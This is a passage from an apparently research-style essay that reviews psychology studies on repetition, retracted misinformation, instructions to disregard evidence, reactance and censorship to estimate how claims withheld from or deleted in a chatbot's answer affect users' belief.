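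The model may mention zinc again when it compares remedies and when it plans its reply, probably in different words. Repetition can still raise belief when the wording changes. In the pooled studies, paraphrases produced an average effect of 0.63 and exact repetitions 0.36, though the difference could easily be chance because only 16 effect sizes involved paraphrases. A summary that rewords the trace could therefore also make a claim familiar. Whether the claim is phrased as a statement or a question may matter more than the exact wording, since repetition doesn't reliably raise belief in headlines phrased as questions. Reading three times in a trace the question of whether zinc helps may have less influence than reading once that it does.

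These extra mentions should add less than the first. They also come close together, and Hassan and Barber's preliminary results suggest that repetitions have more effect when spaced out. So the exposure effect is unlikely to grow in proportion to the number of times a trace mentions a claim.

Traces also contain far-fetched ideas that the model tries out and drops. Ye and colleagues list extremely implausible statements among the exceptions to the repetition effect, but Fazio, Rand and Pennycook found no such exception in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*. A small rise in belief from a very low starting point would still leave most readers unconvinced.

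The answer then recommends rest and fluids. The user hasn't yet had to judge the claim about zinc, but may have to a week later in a pharmacy, when the same claim appears on a packet and seems familiar. By then the user may have forgotten where the claim came from and any doubts about it in the trace.

Leaving the claim out of the answer doesn't affect any step in this sequence. Fluency depends on how often and how recently someone has read a claim, regardless of why it disappeared. The ratings from Hassan and Barber's first experiment show what to expect from the four groups in the invented zinc experiment, if each person in the last three groups reads the claim once in the trace.

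| What the group saw | Earlier readings | Rating after that many readings (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the claim before the question | 0 | 3.76 |
| Saw it in the trace, with no sign of its later fate | 1 | 4.27 |
| Saw it in the trace and knows that the answer left it out | 1 | 4.27 |
| Saw it in the trace and again in the answer | 2 | Between 4.27 and 4.51 |

The exposure effect is 4.27 − 3.76 = +0.51. The withholding effect is zero, because the second and third groups have read the claim equally often. People who also saw the claim in the answer have read it once more, so fluency predicts that they will believe it slightly more than people whose answer withheld it. If the trace had already repeated the claim several times, this difference would be close to zero. The numbers come from trivia and will be wrong in detail for any real chatbot, but fluency predicts a withholding effect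 of zero whatever the exact numbers are. If an experiment found a positive withholding effect with the number of readings held equal, something other than fluency would have to explain it.

Keeping exposure to the claim equal across groups would take some care. A person who sees a paragraph vanish may scroll back to look for it, or take a screenshot and reread it, as some ChatGPT users have learned to do. The third group would then have read the claim more often than the second, and an experimenter could mistake the effect of repetition for a reaction to censorship. Asking only the third group whether they noticed that the claim about zinc was missing could create the same problem, since the question repeats the claim. Visible deletion can also reduce exposure, because text that disappears after a second or two gets less reading time than text that stays.

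### When the trace rejects the claim itself

However, the model rejected many of the withheld claims, and the trace often includes the rejection. A sentence such as "the evidence for zinc is weak, so I shouldn't recommend it" might work like a "false" label, so reading the trace might leave belief in the claim unchanged or even lower it.

The objection is largely right for readers who take in the rejection. A verdict later in the trace resembles the feedback at the end of an exposure phase, which had the largest estimated influence of any cue, and a hedge within the claim resembles a qualifier. The referential account also supports the objection, because someone who reads in a trace that zinc shortens colds, and then that it doesn't, hasn't encountered the same meaning twice.

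But experimenters put their cues where participants will see them, often right beside the statement, whereas a rejection may come forty lines below the claim, in text that many people find tiring. The reader also has to connect the two. "That doesn't hold up" is clear to someone following the argument and useless to someone who has lost track of what "that" refers to. Even a reader who makes the connection has to remember it in the pharmacy, and the red "Advertising" banners show how little an obvious cue may count for a few minutes after casual reading. (Corrections that reach people only after they have accepted and used a claim raise the separate problem of retraction.)

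A rejection in the trace also can't produce a withholding effect by itself. People who read only the trace see the same rejection as people who also read the answer and notice the omission, so it should lower belief equally in both groups. The omission could lower belief further if readers took it as another sign that the claim was false, but a missing sentence is a much weaker cue than a label, and even labels have had mixed results.

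The objection doesn't apply to claims that disappeared for other reasons. When a model leaves out a true remark to keep its answer short, or a filter deletes a list of Nobel laureates because of one name, the reader usually has no judgment of whether the claim is true to find or remember. The exposure effect should be larger for these claims than for ones the model openly rejected, and about the same whether they are true or false.

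## Information people are told to disregard

Repetition can make a claim more believable to people who never notice that it has disappeared. People who do notice are more like newspaper readers who learn that yesterday's report was wrong, or jurors whom a judge orders to ignore what a witness just said. In both of these situations, which psychologists have studied for decades, people learn the information before they find out that they aren't supposed to use it.

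### The warehouse fire

The continued influence effect is the tendency of retracted information to keep affecting people's reasoning. The classic demonstration is an experiment about a fictional warehouse fire, which Johnson and Seifert published in full in 1994 and described earlier in *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992). In the earlier version, 64 students read a booklet of 13 short messages about the fire investigation. Two groups read in the fifth message that a closet in the building contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. One of these groups read a correction on the next page saying that the closet had been empty, and the other read it near the end of the booklet. The control group read from the start that the closet was empty.

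The students then answered ten questions that called for inference, such as what could have caused the explosions and why an insurer might refuse to pay. On average, the control group gave 1.3 answers that implied carelessly stored flammable materials. Students who read the late correction gave 3.5 and those who read the immediate one gave 4.0, a difference that was not reliable. Yet all of the late group and 91% of the immediate group recalled the correction. Rejecting a claim in the next line of a reasoning trace may therefore protect readers less than one would hope.

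That experiment had no group that read about the paint and gas without a correction, so it couldn't show how much influence the correction removed. *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) included such a group. Among 61 students, those who saw no correction averaged 3.88 inferences about the flammable materials, and those who saw one averaged 3.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A third group, which read about the same products in a shop across the street, averaged only 1.13, although 80% of them remembered what the shop sold. If the correction is treated as a form of withholding, the exposure effect is 3.40 − 1.13 = +2.27 and the withholding effect is 3.40 − 3.88 = −0.48.

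The result also depended on how the researchers asked. Across the three groups, 64.5% of the students referred to the flammable materials at least once as if they had been there, but only 13.1% named them when asked directly what was responsible for the fire. Some may have thought that faulty wiring started the fire and the gas made it worse. Even so, people can evidently leave a claim out of their explanation and still use it when they reason about something else. If researchers studying withheld claims asked people only how likely zinc is to shorten a cold, they could miss an effect on what people buy at the pharmacy.

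### Why people keep using a retracted claim

One explanation is that a retraction leaves a gap in the mental model readers build of what happened and why. If they take the paint and gas out of the model, nothing in it explains the explosions and toxic fumes, and they may prefer a discredited cause to none. Another explanation is that people remember both the claim and the retraction, but the claim comes to mind automatically, while recalling the retraction takes effort and sometimes fails.

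Johnson and Seifert tested the first idea with another 81 students by giving some of them a replacement cause, gasoline-soaked rags found in suspicious circumstances.

| What the students read | Inferences about paint and gas |
|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, never corrected | 4.32 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction that the closet was empty | 4.14 |
| Paint and gas, then the correction and the gasoline-soaked rags | 2.60 |
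| Gasoline-soaked rags, with no mention of paint and gas | 2.10 |

The correction alone made almost no difference, while the correction with a replacement cause brought inferences close to the level of students who had never read about the paint and gas. But students given the replacement cause still mentioned the paint and gas 3.25 times on average, compared with 0.29 times for students who had never read about them.

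*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) supports the idea that people's mental models matter. In its experiment, 435 people read about a waterworks that shut down after fish died. They first read that a company had dumped toxic chemicals, and later that no evidence incriminated it. Each statement came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Some participants learned the source just before each statement, and others only after it.

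The sources' credibility affected the final judgments only when participants knew about it in advance. In those groups, how people understood the event while reading accounted for all of the effect of the accuser's credibility and part of the effect of the retractor's. Failed retrieval can't fully explain this, because people who learned about the sources late still had that information in time for the final judgment. Someone who reads a trace and only afterward learns that such text is unreliable is in a similar position.

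If gaps matter, the final answer can work as a correction for some questions. Suppose someone asks what is causing a rash, reads in the trace that it might be a detergent allergy, and then gets an answer that attributes it to heat. Heat explains the rash just as the rags explained the fire, so the detergent should lose much of its influence. Rest and fluids don't displace zinc in the same way, because a cold can have several remedies. A visible deletion may provide no alternative. The notice that replaced DeepSeek's account of the 1989 massacre, for example, contained no other version of events.

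Retracted claims do not always keep their influence. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) reports three experiments in which a single piece of negative information damaged people's impression of someone and was then retracted. One found a small continued influence, and the other two found none. This may be because readers can drop a bad deed from their impression of a person without leaving anything unexplained.

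### How much belief a retraction removes

A retraction usually lowers belief, but often not to the level of people who never encountered the claim. It is harder to establish how much influence remains. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a small remaining effect after correction (r = −0.05). This is about a tenth of a standard deviation, far less than the warehouse experiments suggest.

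A later meta-analysis of misinformation about science, by Chan and Albarracín, found that corrections had an average effect of d = 0.11, which is not reliably different from zero, in the paper's corrected version covering 75 studies. (Like g, d measures a difference in standard deviations.) Corrections therefore appeared to hardly work, but the average combined two different comparisons. One was between people before and after a correction, or between uncorrected and corrected groups. The other was between corrected people and people who had not yet seen, or never saw, the misinformation, and the researchers counted any remaining influence as a negative number.

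Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this combined figure to averaging the results of a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost would give zero, as if the diet had done nothing. When Simmons separated the comparisons, corrections reduced belief by 0.48, while a misinformation effect of 0.39 remained. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) raised the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. In a reply, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend the combined figure as a measure of whether corrections eliminate a misconception, and say they never suggested that corrections do nothing. They estimate the reduction in belief at 0.39, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.50.

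The dispute concerns the same distinction as the zinc example. The reduction in belief corresponds to the withholding effect, and what remains corresponds to the exposure effect. At face value, Simmons's figures imply that a correction removes slightly more than half of the belief that the misinformation added. But Simmons warns against citing the averages because the studies differ so much, and only 28% of the experiments measured both quantities. Chan and Albarracin also found signs that studies with ineffective corrections, and studies in which little misinformation persisted, tend to go unpublished, so both figures may be too high.

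Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were more successful when they were coherent and came from the source of the misinformation. A model that rejects its own earlier claim meets the second condition. But corrections were less successful when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had encountered it several times, or when time passed before the correction. A reasoning trace that returns to zinc five times before dismissing it would make the dismissal less effective, especially for a user who trusts the model.

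Corrections also work better when they identify the claim they are correcting. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026), which recorded readers' eye movements, reports that an explicit reminder of the original claim reduced its continued influence. An answer that leaves out zinc contains no reminder or correction.

### Evidence that a judge excludes

Trials are a closer parallel to deliberate withholding. A witness may mention something that the rules of evidence exclude, such as a rumour or an illegally recorded phone call. The judge then usually orders the jury to disregard it, and jurors are supposed to decide as if they had never heard it. Researchers test whether people can do this using mock jurors, who read or listen to a case and give a verdict.

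In *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and instructing jurors to ignore it did not effectively eliminate that influence. They also concluded that jurors may comply better when the judge gives a reason for excluding the evidence.

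In some experiments, ordering mock jurors to disregard evidence increased its influence on them. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes a study from the 1950s in which mock jurors learned that a defendant had insurance. They awarded more money when the judge ordered them to disregard the insurance than when nobody objected to the information. In Wolf and Montgomery (1977), mock jurors largely set testimony aside when the judge simply ruled it inadmissible, but it influenced them when the judge added a stern warning that they had no choice but to disregard it.

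The usual interpretation is reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened. Jurors who resent being told what they may consider might give the forbidden evidence extra weight. A rival interpretation is that trying not to think about something keeps it in mind, particularly when people are already struggling to follow a complicated trial. Either process could produce a positive withholding effect, in which people rely on information more because they were told not to.

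A larger recent project found no such reversal. Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, recruited 1,432 Americans online to judge an ambiguous case in a series of experiments. In most versions, the defendant was accused of stealing $5,200 from an employer's safe. Some participants also heard about a phone call, recorded without a warrant, in which he admitted the theft. The percentages below are calculated from the odds in the study.

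| What participants heard about the recording | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| The confession, with no instruction | 94% |
| The confession, then an order to disregard it | 82% |
| The confession, then an explanation that the recording violated the defendant's constitutional rights | 83% |
| The confession, then a request to make an effort because disregarding it is difficult | 75% |
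| The confession, then the offer of a small bonus for matching the majority verdict of people who never heard it | 75% |

The plain order removed about a third of the recording's effect, and the most successful instructions removed about half. In the terms of the zinc example, the plain order produced a withholding effect of −12 percentage points and left an exposure effect of +26. Engel and colleagues recruited the baseline group, the group without an instruction and the four instructed groups at different times, so differences between the samples may have contributed to these gaps. They also didn't test an order as stern as Wolf and Montgomery's. Still, their results fit David Sklansky's argument in the *Stanford Law Review* that instructions to disregard evidence probably work, though imperfectly.

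Whether evidence affects verdicts at all depends on the kind of evidence. In the same project, the defendant's criminal record didn't significantly raise the rate of guilty verdicts in any of five versions. Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009) found that mock jurors ignored inadmissible evidence when it was neutral but not when it was unusual. An unusual sentence in a trace may likewise be harder to disregard than a neutral one.

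### Unreliable or merely forbidden

The reason given for disregarding evidence can matter more than the order to disregard it. In *Inadmissible Testimony, Instructions to Disregard, and the Jury*, Kassin and Sommers (1997) gave mock jurors a murder case with weak evidence, and 24% voted to convict. The rate rose to 79% when the judge admitted a wiretapped phone call in which the defendant confessed. In other versions, jurors learned about the call but the judge told them to disregard it. When the judge explained that the recording had been obtained illegally, 55% convicted. When the judge explained that it was barely audible and couldn't be trusted, 24% convicted, the same rate as among jurors who had never heard of the call.

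Reactance alone does not easily explain this pattern. Both orders restricted the jurors' freedom by telling them to disregard the same confession, yet the order citing a bad recording worked completely and the one citing illegal police conduct worked only in part. The jurors seem to have cared about reaching the right verdict. A bad recording is poor evidence of guilt, but a clear confession is still informative even if the police broke the law to get it. Similarly, the table above shows that explaining that the recording violated constitutional rights worked no better than a plain order, and that explanation also gave people no reason to doubt the confession.

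Some jurors therefore use forbidden evidence because they think it is good evidence. Others may be unable to work out what they would have decided without it. In the experiment by Engel and colleagues, some people were offered a bonus for matching the verdicts of a group that never heard the recording, yet they still convicted far more often than that group. The bonus was only 50 cents, but ignoring the recording was the way to win it, and many people evidently misjudged how the case looked without the confession.

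Doubts about whoever introduced the evidence can also reduce its influence. Sandberg and colleagues describe two experiments in which the defence questioned the motives of the press or the prosecutor, and conviction rates fell to about the same level as among people who had never heard the evidence. Their own two experiments combined that kind of suspicion with a substantive reason for the exclusion, a commitment to disregard inadmissible evidence, and a request for advice to future jurors. Mock jurors who received this combination convicted at significantly lower rates than those who received only the judge's instruction.

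### When people forget the reason for doubt

A warning that works at first may lose its effect. In the sleeper effect, a message that came with a reason to distrust it, called a discounting cue, becomes more influential after a delay. The usual explanation is that people forget the cue sooner than the message. In a hypothetical case, a message raises belief by 10 points and a note that its author was paid lowers it by 10, so at first the two cancel out. If after a month 5 points of the message's effect remain but only 1 point of the note's, belief is 4 points higher than if the person had seen neither.

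The sleeper effect has often failed to replicate. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) reports 16 experiments on when it occurs. The effect appeared reliably when people noted the important arguments in the message, received the discounting cue after the message rather than before it, and immediately rated how trustworthy the communicator was. A notice that replaces deleted text comes after the message, but few people who skim a trace note its arguments, and even fewer rate the model's trustworthiness.

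The sleeper effect also can't make the withholding effect positive. If users completely forget that the model dropped the zinc claim, they are in the same position as users who saw the claim and never learned whether the model kept it. A negative withholding effect would therefore shrink towards zero over time, while the exposure effect could grow. If an answer omits a claim and the reader never notices, the reader has no cue to forget.

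### An omission is not an order

Jurors and newspaper readers receive an explicit message to stop relying on a claim, while chatbot users usually receive only an answer that doesn't mention it. The omission neither denies the claim nor asks users to disregard it, so it isn't a retraction. Users who don't notice the omission resemble the people who read about the paint and gas and never saw a correction, or the mock jurors who heard the confession without an instruction to disregard it. These experiments give no reason to expect those users to believe the claim less.

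Users who do notice have to guess why the content was withheld, and their guess may determine whether they believe it less. In the invented zinc example, someone who assumes that the model found the claim false is like a juror who learns that a recording is inaudible, and might drop from 48 back to 40, the average for people who never saw the claim. Someone who assumes that the model was saving space would stay at 48. If three in eight users made the first assumption and the rest made the second, the average would be 48 − (3/8 × 8) = 45, the figure in the original example. Users might assume different reasons for a medical claim than for a political one, which would change the average.

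Unlike chatbot users, jurors also have a duty to obey a judge. Jurors who heard that the police had recorded the call illegally convicted less often than those who were free to use the recording (55% rather than 79%), although the illegality gave them no reason to doubt the confession. Presumably some of them believed the confession and followed the judge's order anyway. A verdict measures what people are willing to act on under the rules of a trial, which is not quite the same as what they believe. An omission for policy reasons should therefore lower a chatbot user's belief less than the illegal recording lowered convictions.

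Visible deletion is closer to a judge's ruling because users can hardly miss it, but the accompanying notices rarely address whether the text was true. A notice that content "may violate" a company's policies resembles the ruling that a recording was illegal, since it identifies a possible rule violation but leaves open whether the text was accurate.

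## Scarcity and reactance

Scarcity and reactance could make the withholding effect positive, whereas repetition should leave it at zero, and corrections and judges' orders usually make it negative. People sometimes want a thing more once they can't have it, so a user who sees a paragraph vanish might care more about it, and perhaps also believe it more, than someone who reads it without interruption.

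In a scarcity effect, people value something more because it is hard to get, whatever the reason. If a pharmacy has only three packets of zinc lozenges left, shoppers may value them more. Reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that someone has threatened or removed. If the pharmacist refuses to sell the lozenges to a customer, that customer may want them more even if the shelf is full. Reactance may also explain why some mock jurors gave extra weight to forbidden evidence.

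### Scarce goods

The psychologist Timothy Brock set out commodity theory in 1968. *Scarcity tactics in marketing* (Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal, 2022) explains its central idea, that people value a commodity more the harder it is to get. Brock defined a commodity as anything useful that one person can pass to another, which includes information as well as concert tickets. He defined value as a commodity's power to affect attitudes and behaviour, so a message gains value if scarcity makes it more persuasive.

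Most tests of the theory have involved shopping. Barton and colleagues combined 416 results from 131 studies that compared scarce products with the same kind of product in normal supply. On average, scarcity improved attitudes to the product by 0.15 standard deviations, desirability by 0.25, purchase intentions by 0.31 and perceived quality by 0.47. A 1991 meta-analysis by Lynn found a correlation of 0.12 between scarcity and perceived value, equivalent to about a quarter of a standard deviation. These averages may be somewhat high, because neither meta-analysis corrects for unpublished studies that found no effect.

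The evidence doesn't transfer easily to a chatbot. Barton and colleagues studied only scarcity caused by limited supply, high demand or a deadline, and they suggest that reactance theory applies better when regulation or another outside constraint keeps people from a product. They also found that limited supply raised purchase intentions by 0.55 for products people buy for pleasure but had almost no effect for practical ones (−0.02, from only ten results). Advice about a cold is closer to a practical product.

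*Effects of supply and demand on ratings of object value* (Worchel, Lee and Adewole, 1975) describes a small experiment that is more relevant to visible deletion. People rated cookies as more valuable when the supply had just dropped from plentiful to scarce than when it had been scarce all along. Losing something apparently matters more than never having had much of it, and a user whose answer disappears has lost something. But participants also rated cookies higher when the shortage came from other people's demand than when it came from an accident, and a deleted answer gives no sign that other people wanted it.

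### Lost freedoms

Jack Brehm published reactance theory in 1966. In *Don't Tread on Me*, Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026) divide the process into four steps: a person has a freedom, something threatens or eliminates it, the person feels reactance, and they then try to restore the freedom. The process can't start unless the person knows about the freedom and feels able to use it.

People can restore a freedom directly by doing the forbidden thing. When American states raised the drinking age from 18 to 21, underage students drank more. People can also watch or encourage others who do it, or turn against whoever imposed the restriction. The forbidden option often becomes more attractive. If nothing they try works, they may give up and stop feeling reactance.

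Early researchers inferred reactance from such outcomes, and Brehm thought it impossible to measure directly. Since 2005, researchers have usually measured it as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts, mostly in studies of pushy messages. In a typical experiment, one group reads that they "must" drink less and another reads that they could consider drinking less. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 33 studies and found that pushier wording increased reactance (r = 0.20). Angrier people were also less persuaded (r = −0.23).

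Those links are too weak to suggest a large effect on opinion. The correlation between pushy wording and anger was 0.21. If both correlations were causal and the wording affected persuasion only through anger, its effect on persuasion would be a negative correlation of about 0.05 (0.21 × 0.23), or a tenth of a standard deviation. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reached broadly similar conclusions from 35 health studies with 10,658 participants, although the results varied a lot between studies. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), an account of that work, describes the link between reactance and persuasion as consistent but relatively weak.

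In these studies, people resisted messages that pressured them. The studies don't show whether people who resent a ban come to agree with the banned material. The main evidence on that question is much older.

### Speeches that students never heard

Three experiments from the 1970s examined how stopping people from hearing a speech affects their opinions. *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change* (Worchel, Arnold and Baker, 1975) reports the third and describes the other two without giving their sample sizes.

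Ashmore, Ramchandra and Jones presented the earliest of these censorship experiments at a conference in 1971. They told participants to expect a speech supporting a position, then said the dean had censored it. A control group only gave their opinions on the position. People in the censored group moved towards the speech's position, including those who had disagreed with it. Ashmore and his colleagues attributed this to reactance, arguing that the dean had threatened people's freedom to hold the view and that people restored that freedom by moving closer to it.

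But a ban also reveals which side the censor is on, and people who dislike the censor may simply prefer the other side. Psychologists call this balancing, after Fritz Heider's theory that people want their opinions to fit their feelings about those who share them. Worchel and Arnold (1973) tried to separate the two explanations by telling some students that a group they liked had censored the speech, and others that a group they disliked had. The students, who had started out neutral on the topic, became keener to hear the speech and more favourable to its position whichever group had censored it, which fits reactance better than balancing.

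In another version, the experimenter said he would overrule the censor and play the speech anyway, which gave students back the freedom to hear it. Their reactions now depended on whether they liked the censor. Students who disliked the censor wanted to hear the speech more than a control group did and agreed with its position more, while those who liked the censor wanted to hear it less and agreed with it less.

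For the 1975 experiment, Worchel and colleagues recruited 194 psychology students at the University of North Carolina. The students came in groups of three to five and expected to hear a tape and rate the speaker. The tape would argue either that police should never be allowed on university campuses, which most students disagreed with, or that mixed dormitories benefit university life, which most agreed with. The experimenter then said he couldn't play the tape because an outside group had objected. He told some students that the group was the YM-YWCA, a Christian organisation they liked, and others that it was the John Birch Society, a far-right organisation they disliked. He also told some students that the group had just finished a two-year study of the subject and wanted the speech held back until the results were ready.

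After the students had rated how much they wanted to hear the tape, a second experimenter asked for their views in what appeared to be an unrelated opinion survey. This experimenter didn't know what the students had been told about the tape. Control students expected to hear the tape and knew of no censorship. The table reverses the original 21-point scales so that higher numbers mean a stronger wish to hear the tape or more agreement.

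| Speech and censor | Wish to hear it | Agreement with its position |
|---|---|---|
| No police on campus, no censorship | About 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Liked censor with expertise | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Liked censor without expertise | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Disliked censor with expertise | 17.2 | 11.1 |
| Disliked censor without expertise | 16.6 | 10.5 |
| Mixed dormitories, no censorship | 11.5 | 14.8 |
| Any of the four censors | 16.1 to 17.1 | 16.6 to 17.1 |

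(The figure of 11.4 is a calculation from the study's test statistics.)

Censorship increased both students' wish to hear the speech and their agreement with it in seven of the eight conditions. In the eighth, an expert censor whom students liked banned a speech they already disagreed with. Their wish to hear it fell, and their agreement didn't change reliably. Students generally liked the YM-YWCA less after it censored the speech, except in this condition.

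Worchel and colleagues also had students rate how good the censor's reason was. Students rated the liked expert's reason no better than the liked non-expert's, yet responded to the two bans in almost opposite ways. The researchers concluded that justifying a ban wouldn't soften the reaction to it. The ratings are weak support for that conclusion because the experiment didn't vary the reason separately. In Kassin and Sommers' experiment, by contrast, mock jurors cared a great deal about why the judge had excluded a confession.

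These effects are striking, and perhaps suspiciously large. In the three police conditions where opinion moved, agreement rose by an average of 4.8 points. Judging by the spread between groups, that is roughly one and a half standard deviations for individual students, or ten times the average effect of scarcity on attitudes to products. Each condition included only six groups, and all the students came from one university at a time when police on campus was a heated issue. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the experiments with larger samples and modern methods. The recent meta-analyses can't confirm or refute these results, because they cover scarce products and pushy wording rather than forbidden speeches.

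The outcome was also agreement with a policy, which isn't quite the same as belief in a factual claim. A student can decide to support mixed dormitories to defy a censor, but it is harder to decide to believe that zinc shortens a cold by about a day for that reason.

### From restricted access to belief

To explain why someone might believe a withheld claim more, an argument from scarcity or reactance needs three premises:

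1. Withholding a claim restricts the user's access to it.
2. Restricted access makes people value the claim more, or makes them resist the restriction.
3. People who value a claim more, or resist its removal, believe it more.

The scarcity explanation is hard to apply here because the user has already seen the claim. The students in the 1970s never heard the speech, whereas a chatbot user may have read in full that zinc lozenges shorten a cold by about a day. If the answer merely leaves that claim out, the user can usually still reread it in the trace with a click, so it has not become scarce.

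A visible deletion takes away the exact wording, the reasons around the claim, and any part of the answer the user hadn't reached. Someone who had read half of DeepSeek's account of the 1989 massacre when it vanished was in the same position as the students regarding the other half, and may badly want to see it. But that curiosity is separate from their response to a withheld claim, which by definition they did see. The loss may also be temporary, since the Chinese services that Ablove and colleagues tested seldom deleted the answer to a question every time.

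The closest match in the old experiments is therefore the version in which the experimenter overruled the censor. Those students gave their opinions before hearing the speech, but they knew they would hear it, so the ban no longer kept anything from them. Reactance apparently disappeared, and their opinions moved towards or away from the speech's position depending on how they felt about the censor. If chatbot users behave similarly, those who distrust the company might believe a deleted claim more, and those who trust it might believe the claim less. The average withholding effect could then be close to zero even if many users changed their minds.

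Whether restricted access provokes resistance depends on how the claim disappears. Reactance requires a freedom that the user knows about. A user who doesn't notice an omission can't resent it, and one who does notice may not feel deprived, since few people expect an answer to repeat everything in the trace. Reactance is most likely when the text is visibly deleted, because the user could read it a moment ago and can see that someone or something took it away.

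Reactance to withheld content may still be weak. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which a controlling message produced more reactance than a supportive one only among people who had felt safe and certain beforehand. Among people who felt uncertain, the two messages had about the same effect. Someone who asks a chatbot about a worrying symptom might react like the uncertain group, although being unsure about a symptom is not the same as feeling generally insecure. Brehm also proposed that people react more strongly to losing a freedom when they have no other way to meet the same need. Researchers have seldom tested this, but if it is true, a user who can get the same information from a search engine or another chatbot would probably react less strongly.

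The step from resistance to belief has the least support. The shopping studies measured how much people wanted a product and how good they thought it was, but a person can want to see a deleted paragraph without thinking it true. Believing the claim is also only one way to restore a freedom, and rarely the most obvious one in a chat window. The user can ask again, try another service, take a screenshot next time or complain about the company. The students had fewer options because they could not get the tape, which may be one reason their opinions moved so far.

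The students could also side with the speaker against the censor, because the two were separate. A user can do something similar when a filter deletes a model's text, as people did when they blamed Google's moderation and praised its model. But when a model leaves its own claim out of the answer, it is both speaker and censor. A user annoyed with the model for leaving out zinc has little reason to trust what it wrote about zinc earlier.

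In the experiments, students' desire to hear the banned speech and their agreement with it rose together. This is the best evidence for a positive withholding effect of this kind, and reactance could explain it, but it doesn't show that wanting to hear the speech caused the change of opinion. The students may have guessed that the speech contained good arguments, or they may have wanted to oppose the censor. They also hadn't heard the message before they lost access to it, and the ban was obvious. The results therefore give some reason to expect belief to rise after visible deletion, but almost no reason to expect this after quiet omission.

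### How users react when a chatbot refuses

In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared ways for a chatbot to decline a request. One study covered technical limits and the other covered policy restrictions. Participants found brief refusals with no explanation the most frustrating and the least useful. They generally liked replies that steered them towards something else.

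In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to judge 3,840 replies to requests that could be innocent or harmful, such as a request for classic jokes. The replies ranged from a flat refusal to a full answer. Replies that gave general information but left out the specifics, without saying so, reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. This fits the idea that people object less to a quiet omission than to an obvious restriction. However, these replies contained more information than a refusal, so some of the difference may reflect their usefulness. Participants were also playing assigned roles, and may have cared less about a missing detail than someone with a real question.

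In the largest of these studies, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 599 Americans 18 questions with prepared answers, some true and some false. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the 18 answers were refusals. People rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones on a five-point scale, but were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals.

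Explanations helped only when refusals were rare. When the system refused twice, explaining that it had too little information or had found conflicting information raised average satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 out of five. When it refused four times, an explanation raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Refusals also didn't change how accurate people thought the system's other answers were, so participants evidently didn't take them as a sign that the system was careful or incompetent. But these refusals cited a lack of knowledge, and a notice about forbidden content might have given a different impression.

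None of these studies could measure belief in a withheld claim, because a person who gets a refusal never sees the text it replaces. Nahar and colleagues asked about accuracy only for the answers people had seen. Zheng and colleagues measured frustration, satisfaction and transparency, but not perceived censorship. Of everything these studies measured, frustration is the closest to reactance.

*Polite But Boring?* (2026) measured reactance to a chatbot's feedback on something participants intended to do. Participants rated statements such as "The message threatened my freedom to choose" and said how irritated and annoyed they felt. Researchers could ask the same questions after a visible deletion and after a quiet omission, and also ask how likely participants think the missing claim is to be true. If reactance raises belief, belief should rise most among the people who feel most restricted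 by the deletion.

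## Suppression read as evidence of truth

The students who came to agree with a banned speech may have been reasoning that nobody bothers to ban a weak speech, rather than defying the censor. This is a suppression inference, in which someone concludes that a claim is probably true or important because it was withheld. It can be sensible, and it requires neither anger nor a wish to recover a lost freedom. But the same kind of reasoning can also lower belief. An editor who pulls a story just before printing may have found out that it was wrong, and a reader who knows this should believe the story less.

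### The arithmetic of a missing claim

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows when belief should rise and when it should fall. It is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after = odds before × P(withheld if true) ÷ P(withheld if false)

The ratio of the two probabilities on the right is the likelihood ratio. If true claims are more likely to disappear than false ones, the ratio is above 1 and a claim's disappearance should raise belief in it.

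Suppose a user reads in a trace that zinc lozenges shorten a cold by about a day, and thinks there is a 30% chance that this is true (odds of 3 to 7). The user then notices that the answer doesn't mention zinc, and can think of two explanations. The numbers in both explanations are invented.

In the censor story, the chatbot's owner also sells cold medicine and hides claims about cheap alternatives. The owner withholds 60% of the true claims but only 30% of the false ones, which threaten its sales less. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2, so the odds double to 6 to 7 and belief rises to about 46%.

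Suppose a careful model checks its claims and withholds 10% of the true ones and 50% of the false ones. Learning that a claim was withheld then multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. The odds fall from 3:7 to 0.6:7, and belief drops from 30% to about 8%.

The user put the claim's probability at 30% after reading it and before noticing the omission, so the withholding effect is the change from 30%. That change is +16 points in the censor story and −22 points in the careful-model story. The effect depends on how differently the remover treats true and false claims, not on how much it removes. An owner who hid 90% of all claims about zinc, true or false, would be censoring more, but the deletions would be no evidence about whether a given claim was true.

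Most users can't be sure which story is right. If a user gives the censor story a probability of q and the careful-model story the rest, then:

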